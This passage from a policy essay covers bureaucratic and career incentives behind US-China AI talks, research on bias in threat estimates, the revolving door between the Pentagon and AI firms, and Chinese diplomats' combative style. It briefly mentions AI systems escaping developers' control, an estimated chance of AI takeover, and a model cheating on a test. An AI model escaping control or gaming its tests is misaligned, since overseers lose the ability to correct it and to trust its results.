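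Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks. Semafor found that senators' reactions didn't follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and expected it to use the talks to steal intellectual property. In July, former American officials defended the talks on grounds a hawk could accept, as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

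Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer ran the talks for the United States. Neither works for a security agency. China's commerce ministry also treated the first session as part of its trade consultations with Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a Pentagon or intelligence official who proposed them.

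Bessent spoke hawkishly about China throughout. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, less than two weeks before he met Chinese officials in New York, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He may have been protecting himself, but he may equally have meant it, and as a Treasury secretary about to negotiate, he also had reason to sound tough to the other side.

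At the New York meeting on September 20, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

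After another summit in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip. He promoted the agreement on television, so he probably didn't expect to be punished for it.

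So far the talks seem to have helped Bessent, or at least not hurt him. He had the president's backing, and some Democrats wanted more diplomacy. Two days before the New York meeting, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats (2026) published *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*. The senators looking for someone to blame over China were asking about smuggled chips and the Commerce Department. The administration tightened chip restrictions on November 16, days before the Shenzhen summit, which made it harder to say that Bessent had traded chips for talks.

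But it is too early to judge Bessent's case. The China specialists wrote most of their reports during the Second World War and lost their careers years later, after the Communists had won. Bessent's reputation could similarly suffer years from now if China gains a clear lead in AI or misuses the incident channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert.

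The channel could help if an AI system escaped its developers' control, since a warning might stop the other country from mistaking the system's actions for an attack. The agreement on military decisions is less relevant, because a misaligned model could do great harm without anyone connecting it to a weapon. Like the Incidents at Sea agreement, both measures deal with accidents and leave each side free to keep building. A negotiated slowdown would require American companies and military programs to give something up, so an official who proposed one would be closer to Warnke's position than Warner's. AI companies have asked for coordination with China on safety standards and for slower development, but Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the administration has flatly rejected calls to slow down, citing the race with China.

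## Measured bias in threat estimates and policy advice

We can't tell from a few careers like Warner's and Warnke's whether officials lean toward alarm in ordinary years. To look for a general pattern, researchers have counted missiles in old intelligence estimates, wrong answers on surveys, words in White House records and ministers from outside the leader's party.

### Soviet missiles and the president's beliefs

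Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* compares secret American estimates of Soviet long-range nuclear forces with figures that independent researchers compiled after the Cold War. It covers 317 estimates and forecasts of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers under the seven presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan. The more hawkish the president, the more the agencies overestimated Soviet forces. A rise of one standard deviation in hawkishness, roughly the typical distance of a president from the average, went with an overestimate about 60 weapons larger for each kind of weapon.

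Reading alarming estimates may make a president more hawkish, so Latham measured hawkishness from speeches that each president gave before receiving secret briefings. A program checked whether the president's vocabulary was closer to that of the most conservative or the most liberal tenth of House members in debates on defense. Reagan scored as the most hawkish and Johnson as the least. A standard left-right score gave a similar overall result.

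Latham explains the pattern by career concerns, and the explanation doesn't require a vain president. Suppose a president thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the Soviet threat is high. Half of all CIA directors are always right, and the other half are right 70 percent of the time, but the president can't tell which kind is in office. This president expects an excellent director to report a high threat 80 percent of the time and a mediocre one to do so only 62 percent of the time. An alarming report therefore raises the chance, in the president's eyes, that the director is excellent from 50 to 56 percent. A reassuring report lowers it to 34 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

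A mediocre director who wants to keep the job thus has a reason to suppress reassuring evidence. If the president thinks the chance of a high threat is only 20 percent, the director has the same reason to suppress alarming evidence. Such deference to the president produces alarm under hawks and complacency under doves. The record partly fits this pattern. The agencies counted too few Soviet land-based missiles under Johnson and far too many after Nixon's first years. But under Eisenhower, whose speeches were relatively dovish, they described a fast-growing missile force before the Soviet Union had deployed any of these missiles.

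The risk of being found out limits how much directors distort their reports, because a report that proves wrong shows that its director is not one of the excellent ones. Directors should therefore distort most when nobody can check their estimates soon. Latham found some support for this: errors followed the president's hawkishness two to four times as strongly in forecasts of later years as in estimates of the current year, although the statistical evidence for a difference was weak. Judgments about AI loss of control are harder to check than missile counts, so by this logic directors would distort them even further toward what the president already believed.

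The pattern held in the years before 1977, when new presidents didn't routinely replace the CIA director, which suggests that it didn't arise just because hawkish presidents hired hawkish intelligence chiefs. The reports were also top secret, so their writers were probably not trying to win over Congress or the public.

The main weakness is that there were only seven presidents. When Latham reduced the data to one average error per president, the link was still positive but could have been due to chance. When he measured errors as percentages, the result based on speeches held only if he excluded the Eisenhower years.

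Deference can also lead agencies to understate an enemy's strength to make a war look winnable. In the mid-1960s American strategy in Vietnam depended on killing Communist fighters faster than the Communists could recruit them, and military intelligence persistently undercounted the guerrillas. Latham recounts how Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, found captured documents that put the number in one province at ten times the official figure. Senior officials filed his memo in a folder marked "indefinite hold". When another CIA officer, George Carver, later gave President Johnson the higher estimates, he thought afterwards, "There's a nice, promising career shot to hell". Johnson thanked him instead, and Carver's mistaken fear fits Hinterleitner and Sager's point that officials respond to the threat they perceive.

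### Overconfidence among 1,894 officials

Officials may misjudge threats even when they have no president to please. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four military colleges. About three-quarters were serving military officers and the rest were civilians. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

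A single such judgment is hard to grade, because someone who gives a 70 percent chance of victory and then loses may just have been unlucky. Friedman therefore grouped judgments by the probability officials gave. If officials were well calibrated, statements they rated 90 percent likely would be true 90 percent of the time. In these surveys, 57 percent of such statements were true. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

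Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose an official says 90 percent for ten statements, and six are true. The six true statements score 0.01 each and the four false ones 0.81 each, for an average of 0.33. Without knowing anything more, the official could have scored 0.24 by saying 60 percent every time. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.25. Ninety-six percent of officials would have done better by being less certain about every judgment.

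Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. To rule out wording as the cause, Friedman used pairs of opposite questions. For example, some participants estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to each pair should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110 percent.

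These false positives can concern good outcomes as well as threats. An official asked whether two countries will agree to a ceasefire may overrate the chance that they will. Because officials tend to overrate whatever possibility they are asked about, they inflate threats if their agency mostly asks about threats. Friedman suggests this may have happened with Iraq's aluminum tubes, because analysts concentrated on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons when they should have compared the chances that the tubes were for centrifuges or for rockets. Similarly, an agency that asks only what a rival might do with AI could overrate those dangers and never estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

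The public made much the same errors. When 775 people recruited online took one of the surveys, the statements they rated 80 percent likely to be true were true 55 percent of the time, the same as for the officials. These people didn't have to worry about promotions or inquiries, so bureaucratic incentives can't fully explain the officials' overconfidence. Incentives may help explain why agencies haven't corrected it. Friedman notes that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism, which looks like blame avoidance.

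Brief feedback made officials' estimates more accurate. Friedman randomly chose about half of one set of participants to read about earlier participants' overconfidence, which took two minutes on average. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), almost entirely because their estimates were more cautious. But even after this training, the average official did worse than someone who answered 50 percent to every question would have. Each official took only one survey, so the study didn't test whether the improvement lasted.

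Survey answers are quick intuitions, while an agency's written estimates go through more review. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were not confident enough. Fear of blame could explain this caution, since it gives analysts a reason to hedge, but so could careful review. Experiments in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* suggest that individual biases often survive group discussion.

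### Whether the agency predicts the advice

If Miles's law holds, diplomats should favor talks and defense officials should favor force. Schub's *Informing the Leader* tests this against 61 occasions, from Eisenhower to Carter, when a president considered using force. In nearly half of them, State Department officials and civilian Pentagon officials took similar positions. The Pentagon civilians were more aggressive in 30 percent of cases and the diplomats in 25 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

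Individual officials also changed sides. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia, while Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved. Three years later, Laird opposed using heavy bombers against industrial sites around Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers accepted their use.

The agencies did differ in what their officials talked about. Schub trained a program to separate advice on military matters, such as an enemy's forces, from advice on political ones, such as its resolve or internal divisions. State Department officials were about 60 percent more likely than others to stress political matters. They also used about 12 percent more words that express uncertainty, partly because an enemy's resolve is harder to observe than its forces. Before the United States intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilize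 the island, but a State Department official warned that the loyalty of troops outside the capital was still uncertain.

A president who listens mainly to the Pentagon may get overconfident advice, even if it is no more hawkish than other advice. Advice about AI could have the same problem, because misalignment is much harder to measure than a rival's stock of chips.

Schub argues that presidents limit self-serving advice because they choose their advisers, watch them closely in a crisis and can dismiss them. The evidence covers only crises and mostly concerns advice given directly to the president. Self-interest may be stronger among lower-level officials, or in routine work such as preparing budgets. Much of AI policy is routine work, so Miles's law could still apply to it.

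An adviser's personal views seem to matter more than their agency. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) draws on records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and advisers from 1947 to 1988, and uses biographies to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was. More hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice, and presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, after allowing for the president's own hawkishness.

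This is good evidence that it matters who gets the job, which supports self-selection, or selection by presidents, as an explanation more than pressure from the agency. But the biographies include professional experience, so the estimates can't fully separate the views people brought into government from those they acquired there.

### What reaches the leader

Sound advice may never reach the leader. Jost argues in *Bureaucracies at War* that states often miscalculate because of the rules for who may advise the leader and who may share information. In an integrated system, officials from different agencies have regular access to the leader and can check one another's reports. In a siloed system, officials can reach the leader but can't see what other agencies know, so mistakes go unchallenged. In a fragmented system, the leader keeps the agencies at a distance, and officials have little reason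 to gather information that nobody will use.

In 1961, for example, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, set up military outposts on disputed land along the Chinese border, thinking China was unlikely to retaliate. His defense advisers feared that nearby Chinese deployments made the outposts impossible to hold. In 1999 Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-held Kashmir, although Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries would not tolerate it. Jost also includes the American escalation in Vietnam in 1965, even though war games had predicted that bombing would fail. That case is less convincing, because Gelb and Betts showed that Johnson received plenty of pessimistic advice.

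In each of these cases, the information that failed to get through was a reason for restraint. One would expect this, because Jost was studying conflicts that states started and came to regret. When leaders do nothing because a correct warning never reached them, there may be no such conflict to study.

Jost argues that leaders who feel threatened by well-informed officials may prefer to accept poor information. Such officials can oppose the leader in public debate or, in some countries, remove the leader by force.

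Leaders also choose their advisers. *Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis 2024) examined defense and foreign ministers in 58 countries from 1963 to 2021. Leaders from dovish parties were more than twice as likely as leaders from hawkish parties to appoint independents or members of other parties. President Obama made such an appointment when he kept Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defense secretary. Leaders from both kinds of party did this less as they approached reelection.

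Malis uses a mathematical model to explain the pattern. A rival is less likely to provoke a leader who takes advice from a hawk, because the leader will probably fight back. But the hawk will sometimes recommend fighting when it isn't worthwhile. A politically independent minister can also protest publicly if a dovish leader backs down, and voters will take the protest as a sign that the leader is too soft. To avoid such a protest, the leader may fight despite preferring not to.

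A dovish leader may therefore appoint a hawk to deter rivals, to reassure voters, or both. Only reassuring voters involves fear of blame. Malis calls the evidence descriptive, and it can't show which motive led to any one appointment.

### Agreements and conflicts

None of these researchers found that officials lean toward alarm regardless of what their leader believes. Latham, Jost and Malis give the leader a large role, through the leader's beliefs, rules or appointments. Friedman's results suggest that some errors occur without a career motive, but general overconfidence wouldn't explain why errors about Soviet forces rose and fell with the president's hawkishness.

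Schub thinks the power to dismiss advisers keeps them honest, but in Latham's model it makes them dishonest. Both could be right if the effect depends on how soon the president can check what advisers say. A false claim about troop movements may be exposed within days, but a CIA director may have left office long before anyone can check a forecast of missile numbers.

The findings of Jost and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with Latham's. If advisers only repeated what the president believed, their own hawkishness would make no difference after accounting for the president's. But the two studies cover different kinds of work, and a president may welcome disagreement about what to do while thinking less of an intelligence director who contradicts his view of the enemy.

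These researchers didn't set out to compare threats from rivals with diffuse hazards. Friedman asked some officials whether 2022 would be the hottest year on record, but most of the questions concerned military, economic and political affairs. If Latham's model also applies to hazards without an enemy, a president who dismissed the danger of AI loss of control would receive reassuring reports about it, while one who feared it would receive alarming reports, some of them exaggerated.

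## Moves between government, defense contractors and AI firms

Officials may want to please future employers as well as presidents. Most officials eventually need another job, and some of the best-paid jobs are at companies that sell to the office they are leaving. People also move from those companies into government. Critics call this movement in both directions the revolving door.

Moves between government and industry could influence decisions through the hope of a future job, contacts from a previous one, or a shared outlook. An officer who hopes to work for a missile company may judge its missile leniently, or avoid questioning the threat the missile is meant to counter. After the officer leaves government, former colleagues still return the officer's calls. A shared outlook can influence decisions without any favors, because people who spend their careers among the same offices and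 companies may sincerely come to agree that the rival is strong and that the answer is to buy more technology.

The evidence should look different in each case. If the prospect of a job influences officials, they should favor likely employers most in their last years in office. If contacts matter, the company that hires the official should benefit, mainly in its dealings with the official's old office, and the benefit should fade as former colleagues retire. A shared outlook should help competing companies equally and appear even in officials who never leave government.

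### How many officials move

The best counts come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) matched Pentagon personnel files with tax records and found that, in 2019, 14 large contractors employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials who had left the Pentagon since 2014. Of these, 94 percent were acquisition officials, who are mid-ranking officers and civilians who manage programs or award contracts. Of the 102 senior officials, 75 were generals or admirals.

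That is under 2 percent of the roughly 100,000 senior and acquisition officials who left in those years. But the count covers only 14 companies, and officials may change their behavior in the hope of jobs they never get. Companies also don't always know which of their employees are former officials. Ten of the contractors reported a total of 816 such employees, while GAO's records showed 1,149.

Nine weapons developers employed 1,649 of the 1,718 former officials. McKesson, which sells medicines, had $2.7 billion in Pentagon contracts that year but employed ten or fewer. Weapons companies may hire former officials for their contacts or for their knowledge of weapons, and we can't tell which from the counts.

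Older figures are based on different definitions, so they don't show a trend. *Brass Parachutes*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites GAO's finding that 52 contractors employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials in 2006. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989) counted about 6,600 former officers and civilians at defense contractors in 1986 and 1987, but included only people with security clearances for industry work.

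*Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations* (Levine, Barna and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Pentagon's ethics office, found that only about 2 percent of the most senior officials went on to work for the ten largest contractors and about a quarter for the top 100. Roughly a third worked for think tanks, universities and other nonprofits, and two-thirds for other employers, including small consulting firms. The shares add up to more than 100 percent, evidently because some officials had more than one job. A count of contractors' employees could easily miss a retired general who advises weapons companies through a consulting firm.

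### What investors expect

Luechinger and Moser (2014), in *The value of the revolving door*, studied how share prices reacted to announcements that people were moving between companies and the Pentagon. They covered every Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointee of six administrations. For each announcement, they calculated the abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that general market movements don't explain.

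A study by Luechinger and Moser found that a company's shares rose by about 0.8 percent when someone connected with it got a government post, and by 0.8 to 1.05 percent when it hired a former official, according to HuffPost. For a company worth $50 billion, a 0.8 percent rise is $400 million. An earlier version of the study reported larger effects for top posts and for less expected announcements, which makes sense if the news itself moved the price.

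Placebo tests on close competitors showed no such effect. If investors had expected the new official to win a bigger defense budget, competitors' shares should have risen too. The study therefore supports the claim that investors expected an advantage for one company more than the claim that these moves make officials more hawkish. It also can't show whether investors expected the company to receive favors or just to understand better what the Pentagon wanted. Luechinger and Moser acknowledge that earlier research on political connections in the United States had produced conflicting results.

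### The cooling-off rules

Several federal rules limit what former officials may do. GAO lists the main ones for the Pentagon:

- Officials who held certain roles on a contract worth more than $10 million can't accept pay from that contractor for a year, unless they work for a division that makes something different.
- Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific contract or case that they worked on personally and substantially. For matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year, the ban lasts two years.
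- Senior officials can't represent an employer before their old agency for a year.
- One- and two-star officers can't lobby on Pentagon matters for a year, and three- and four-star officers can't for two. Similar limits apply to civilians of equivalent rank. Senator John McCain introduced these bans in 2017.

The rules on these moves mostly cover government contracts and contact with officials, so a general who exaggerates the threat from China in a way that helps every arms manufacturer would probably break none of them. The older criminal restrictions also let former officials advise a company behind the scenes, even on a contract they once ran, as long as they share no inside information.

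Enforcement is light. The Pentagon's inspector general told GAO that his office does not track violations. In one case, the inspector general found that a Pentagon product manager had worked on a large cloud-computing contract while seeking a job at Amazon, and made false statements about the negotiations. The Justice Department declined to prosecute.

In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen McCain's rules. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster*, the proposal would end the one-year lobbying ban and McCain's limits on behind-the-scenes work. It would keep the two-year ban for the most senior people but apply it only to the part of the department where they had served in their final year. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* quotes a critic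 who says the changes would help companies win contracts through connections instead of the quality of their work.

The Pentagon used language from Levine and colleagues' report to argue that the rules hurt recruitment and retention, but the report only partly supports this. Levine and colleagues found no measurable effect on retention and relatively weak anecdotal evidence that officers retired early to avoid the longer ban. They found stronger anecdotal evidence that the rules discouraged civilians with specialized skills from joining.

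Congress had not settled the matter by mid-September, when POGO (2026) reported that the House and Senate were about to negotiate a final defense bill. A separate House bill, which went to committee in April, would move in the opposite direction by banning former senior officials across the executive branch from lobbying for five years (LegiList, *HR 8544*, 2026).

### AI companies and the Pentagon

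GAO's 14 contractors included no AI developers, but security officials have since taken prominent jobs at AI companies. Paul Nakasone led the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. OpenAI put him on the board's safety and security committee and emphasized his cybersecurity experience. Sasha Baker, a former acting head of policy at the Pentagon, became OpenAI's head of national security policy. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American side at the 2024 Geneva talks. In 2025, it appointed an advisory council that included a former acting defense secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA.

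Technology executives have also moved into government. Michael Kratsios was acting head of the Pentagon's research office in 2020, then went to Scale AI, a data company with military contracts, and returned in 2025 as the White House science adviser. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, now runs the Pentagon research office. Michael Obadal left Anduril, which makes drones and military software, for the Army's second-highest civilian post.

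The Army has also brought in executives without asking them to leave their companies. In June 2025 it created a reserve unit called Detachment 201. Its members would enter as lieutenant colonels, according to DefenseScoop's *Army recruits officers from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir*. The first four were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. Three more joined in June 2026: the technology chief of the internet company Cloudflare, a managing director of an investment firm, and a former Reddit executive.

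Members serve at least 112 hours a year and may work remotely. In *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*, Baker (2026) quotes an Army spokesman saying that members must disclose their finances and stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests. But an executive can still help their company by persuading the Army to use more AI, without mentioning a particular product.

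The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports that Palantir won an $823 million Army contract and that Sankar reportedly holds more than $200 million in the company's stock and options. The Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, has asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the executives' Army appointments break conflict-of-interest laws.

New arrivals don't necessarily help the old contractors. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said he would count it a success if one of the largest contractors went out of business within two years and the rest became stronger. An official hoping for a job at Lockheed Martin probably wouldn't say that, though one hoping to join a start-up might.

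### Speed or caution?

AI companies have reasons to favor speed. The military buys their products, and they can cite the race with China to argue against regulation. But some companies warn that AI could escape human control, so their former employees might bring that concern into government.

Paul Christiano is the clearest example of how these moves can carry concern about loss of control into government. He led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, then founded a nonprofit research group. In 2023 he said there was perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. The next year he became head of AI safety at the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. But he already held his views when he arrived, and Commerce hired him for an office whose job was AI safety. His case doesn't show that a former lab employee would have the same effect in a Pentagon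 office whose job is to deploy AI quickly.

Detachment 201 shows little sign of such an effect so far. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) describes the first group's work on munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's factories, autonomous systems and defenses against drones, but doesn't mention misalignment or loss of control. The members may have raised these subjects privately, but the Army recruited them to speed up modernization.

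Emil Michael has pressed for rapid use of AI throughout the Pentagon. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that competition with rival states can make organizations less willing to evaluate and debate new technology. Michael's business background may have shaped his views, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, a former television host and Army officer, also wants AI adopted quickly, so a career in technology isn't needed to explain the policy.

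Some officials favor obstructing China's AI because they fear the technology itself, so concern about loss of control can accompany hawkishness toward China. Anthropic hired Chhabra despite his record on export controls. An official from a safety-minded company could therefore be both more hawkish than a colleague and more worried about loss of control.

Overall, the prospect of a later job in industry probably still encourages officials to favor weapons and speed, because weapons developers hire so many former officials. But an official who wants to work for Anthropic or on OpenAI's safety staff has a reason to learn about loss of control. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models may weaken that incentive by making ties to the company a liability.

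A proper test would compare the advice given on the same decisions by officials from safety-minded AI companies, other technology companies and outside the industry. Researchers would also need to know what each official believed before joining their previous employer, or they could mistake self-selection for the employer's influence. There are currently too few such officials for a convincing comparison.

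### The case for allowing these moves

Defenders of the revolving door say it gives the government expertise. People interviewed by Levine and colleagues said that former officials explain military needs to companies and new technology to the military. The large contractors would sell to the Pentagon anyway, but many newcomers might never do so without this help. Most of the people interviewed were current or former officials, who have an interest in keeping these jobs available. Still, their description is plausible, and a company that misunderstands what soldiers need will probably build the wrong thing.

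The argument is stronger for AI because private companies train the most capable models and employ many of the people who know how those models fail. If the government couldn't hire these people, it would have to rely more on what the companies told it. Practitioners already worry about depending on vendors. Someone who has seen a model cheat on a test while working at a lab may also ask better questions about the next model's test results.

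But the need for expertise doesn't justify relaxing every rule. A researcher who tests models for the government for two years and then returns to a lab can easily obey a lobbying ban, because the lab job isn't lobbying. A ban on working for AI companies at all would discourage many more researchers from joining the government. The government would therefore lose much less expertise if it only stopped former officials from lobbying, and current ones from judging companies they recently worked for or hope to join.

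## Career incentives of Chinese diplomats and security officials

Chinese diplomats' careers depend on the Communist Party, whose Organization Department controls senior appointments and whose discipline inspectors investigate both corruption and disloyalty. The diplomats never face a Senate confirmation hearing, and few can hope for a later job at an arms company. Since 2019 some have become famous for insulting foreign governments, so their careers are a good test of whether officials learn to sound tough even when they don't have to worry about elections.

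### An old fear of seeming disloyal

Peter Martin's history of the diplomatic corps, *China's Civilian Army* (2021), traces the fear of seeming disloyal to 1949. Zhou Enlai, the first foreign minister, told his diplomats to think of themselves as soldiers in civilian clothes and sent army officers to run many of the first embassies. Diplomats usually met foreigners in pairs so each could report on the other. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of 1966 to 1976 against supposed enemies within the party, junior staff denounced their ambassadors and the ministry sent many diplomats to do farm labor. Martin argues that diplomats sometimes care more about avoiding accusations of disloyalty than about how foreigners see China.

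Xi Jinping and Wang Yi, the foreign minister, still tell diplomats that they are a "civilian army", according to *Who Are China's Diplomats?* (Scobell, Li and McFarland, 2026).

Promotion records fit part of Martin's account. Of 1,357 people who held senior diplomatic posts between 1949 and 2023, about 13 percent reached the rank of vice-minister. Up to 2014, diplomats who had spent more of their senior careers abroad were less likely to reach that rank. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of postings abroad was associated with 48 percent lower odds of promotion.

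A simple explanation for why time abroad hurts diplomats' careers is that those in Beijing get to know the people who can help them rise. Suspicion of people who live among foreigners seems a less likely cause, because time abroad would then have hurt most during upheavals such as the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests, and it didn't. Outside the Cultural Revolution, the party has also rarely removed senior diplomats on disciplinary grounds, so diplomats may fear punishment more than the risk warrants.

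After 1982, diplomats whose posts had involved more international disputes were promoted more often, while overseeing more treaties made no consistent difference. The records show only that a dispute occurred, so these diplomats may have been rewarded for confrontation or for calming disputes down. The records also end five years before the combative style spread.

### When the combative style spread

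Foreign journalists called the new style "wolf warrior" diplomacy, after a series of Chinese action films about fighting China's enemies. Gui Congyou, the ambassador to Sweden, adopted it early. The Wire China's *China's Wolfpack* (2021) reports that he told Swedish radio that China had fine wine for its friends and shotguns for its enemies. Sweden's foreign ministry summoned him more than 40 times in two years. Zhao Lijian, then at the embassy in Pakistan, quarreled on Twitter with a former American national security adviser in July 2019.

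The ministry's official language changed in the same month. Lim, Ito and Zhang (2025), in *Unpacking China's Wolf Warrior Diplomacy*, scored how positive or negative the wording was in 34,607 answers that its spokespeople gave at press conferences from 1997 to 2023. Answers that mentioned members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, became more negative in July 2019 and again in early 2020, then slightly less negative from September 2022. Other answers stayed about as positive as before, so negative words about the pandemic can't fully explain the change. The tone had also become more negative around 2000, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

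Dai and Luqiu (2022), in *Wolf Warriors and Diplomacy in the New Era*, also found that press conferences became more hostile under Xi, though only on specific issues. Combative messages made up only about 5 percent of Chinese diplomats' posts on Twitter, and The Diplomat's *China’s Wolf Warriors Aren’t the Majority of the Pack* (2022) describes most of the rest as positive in tone.

### Orders, ambition, fear and nationalism

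Martin thinks diplomats copied Zhao because they "noticed that the shift in tone was being rewarded" (quoted in Brazys, Dukalskis and Müller, 2022, *Leader of the Pack?*). If ambitious individuals had driven the change, we would expect some spokespeople to sound much harsher than others, but Lim and colleagues found only modest differences. However, spokespeople often read prepared answers, so ambassadors may have had more room to compete.

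Lim and colleagues think the most likely cause of the change in tone is the party's tighter control of the foreign ministry. In January 2019 the party made Qi Yu, a deputy head of the Organization Department with no experience of foreign affairs, the ministry's party secretary. Discipline inspectors arrived that September and in January 2020 criticized the ministry for failing to carry out Xi's ideas on diplomacy. The tone had already changed by July 2019, so the inspection can't have started the change, but it may have reinforced it. Qi's arrival could have started it, although Lim and colleagues don't claim to have proved this.

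*Have China's Wolf Warriors Gone Extinct?* (Jost 2024) puts more weight on foreign criticism. In 2018 and 2019, Western governments increasingly condemned the internment camps in Xinjiang and the handling of protests in Hong Kong, and Chinese leaders saw this as a threat to the party's rule. Xi reportedly told diplomats in 2019 to show a "fighting spirit". Jost doubts that public nationalism was the main cause, because it had been strong since the 1990s and didn't surge in the late 2010s.

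An order from Xi and a diplomat's career interest are hard to separate, because the party that gives the order also decides who gets promoted. But the evidence suggests that Chinese diplomats were following their leader more than guessing what the public wanted.

Chinese diplomats also softened their tone when the leadership seemed to want it. In May 2021 Xi told a Politburo study session that China should present a more "lovable" image. Brazys and colleagues scored more than 200,000 tweets from before and after the session. Compared with other Chinese accounts, those based in OECD countries became friendlier by 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations. That is roughly the difference between a tweet hinting that foreigners are unfairly blaming China for Covid and one noting that more countries are approving Chinese vaccines.

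The harsher style returned in November 2025, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, discussed military support for Taiwan. Xue Jian, the Chinese consul general in Osaka, responded with a post about cutting off a "dirty neck". RUSI's *What are China’s New Wolf Warriors Really Fighting For?* suggests that such displays may have helped senior diplomats prove their loyalty during a year of purges. This is plausible but speculative, and Takaichi's remarks would have angered Beijing in any year.

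### How foreigners react

If the style damages China's reputation while helping diplomats' careers, the career incentive works against the national interest. Jost cites experiments by Daniel Mattingly and James Sundquist, who showed people in India real tweets by Chinese diplomats. They surveyed 4,677 people in two rounds, before and just after a border clash in June 2020 in which Chinese troops killed at least 20 Indian soldiers. Friendly tweets about aid improved opinions of China by about a tenth of a standard deviation, even after the clash. Tweets attacking the United States had almost no effect before the clash. After it, they made people think worse of the Chinese and better of Americans, though Mattingly and Sundquist had not planned that comparison.

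Experiments closer to China had similar results. Waseda University's *Impact of China's "Wolf Warrior Diplomacy" on Public Opinion in East Asia* (2026) found that combative messages made people in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan view China less favorably, especially in South Korea. But Xi may have mainly wanted to silence critics or look strong at home, and the experiments didn't measure whether the messages did either.

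### Zhao, Qin and Liu

Zhao Lijian rose quickly. According to Caixin's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian Transferred to Ocean Affairs Department* (2023), he became deputy head of the foreign ministry's information department in August 2019, a month after the Twitter quarrel, and a spokesperson in February 2020. In January 2023 the ministry made him a deputy head of the department for boundaries and oceans. The Japan Times (2023) called this technically a lateral move, but to a far less prominent post. The most likely reason for the transfer is a change of policy, since the ministry's tone had begun to soften the previous September. The ministry wasn't punishing combative diplomats in general, because Hua Chunying, another spokesperson from those years, became a vice-minister in 2024.

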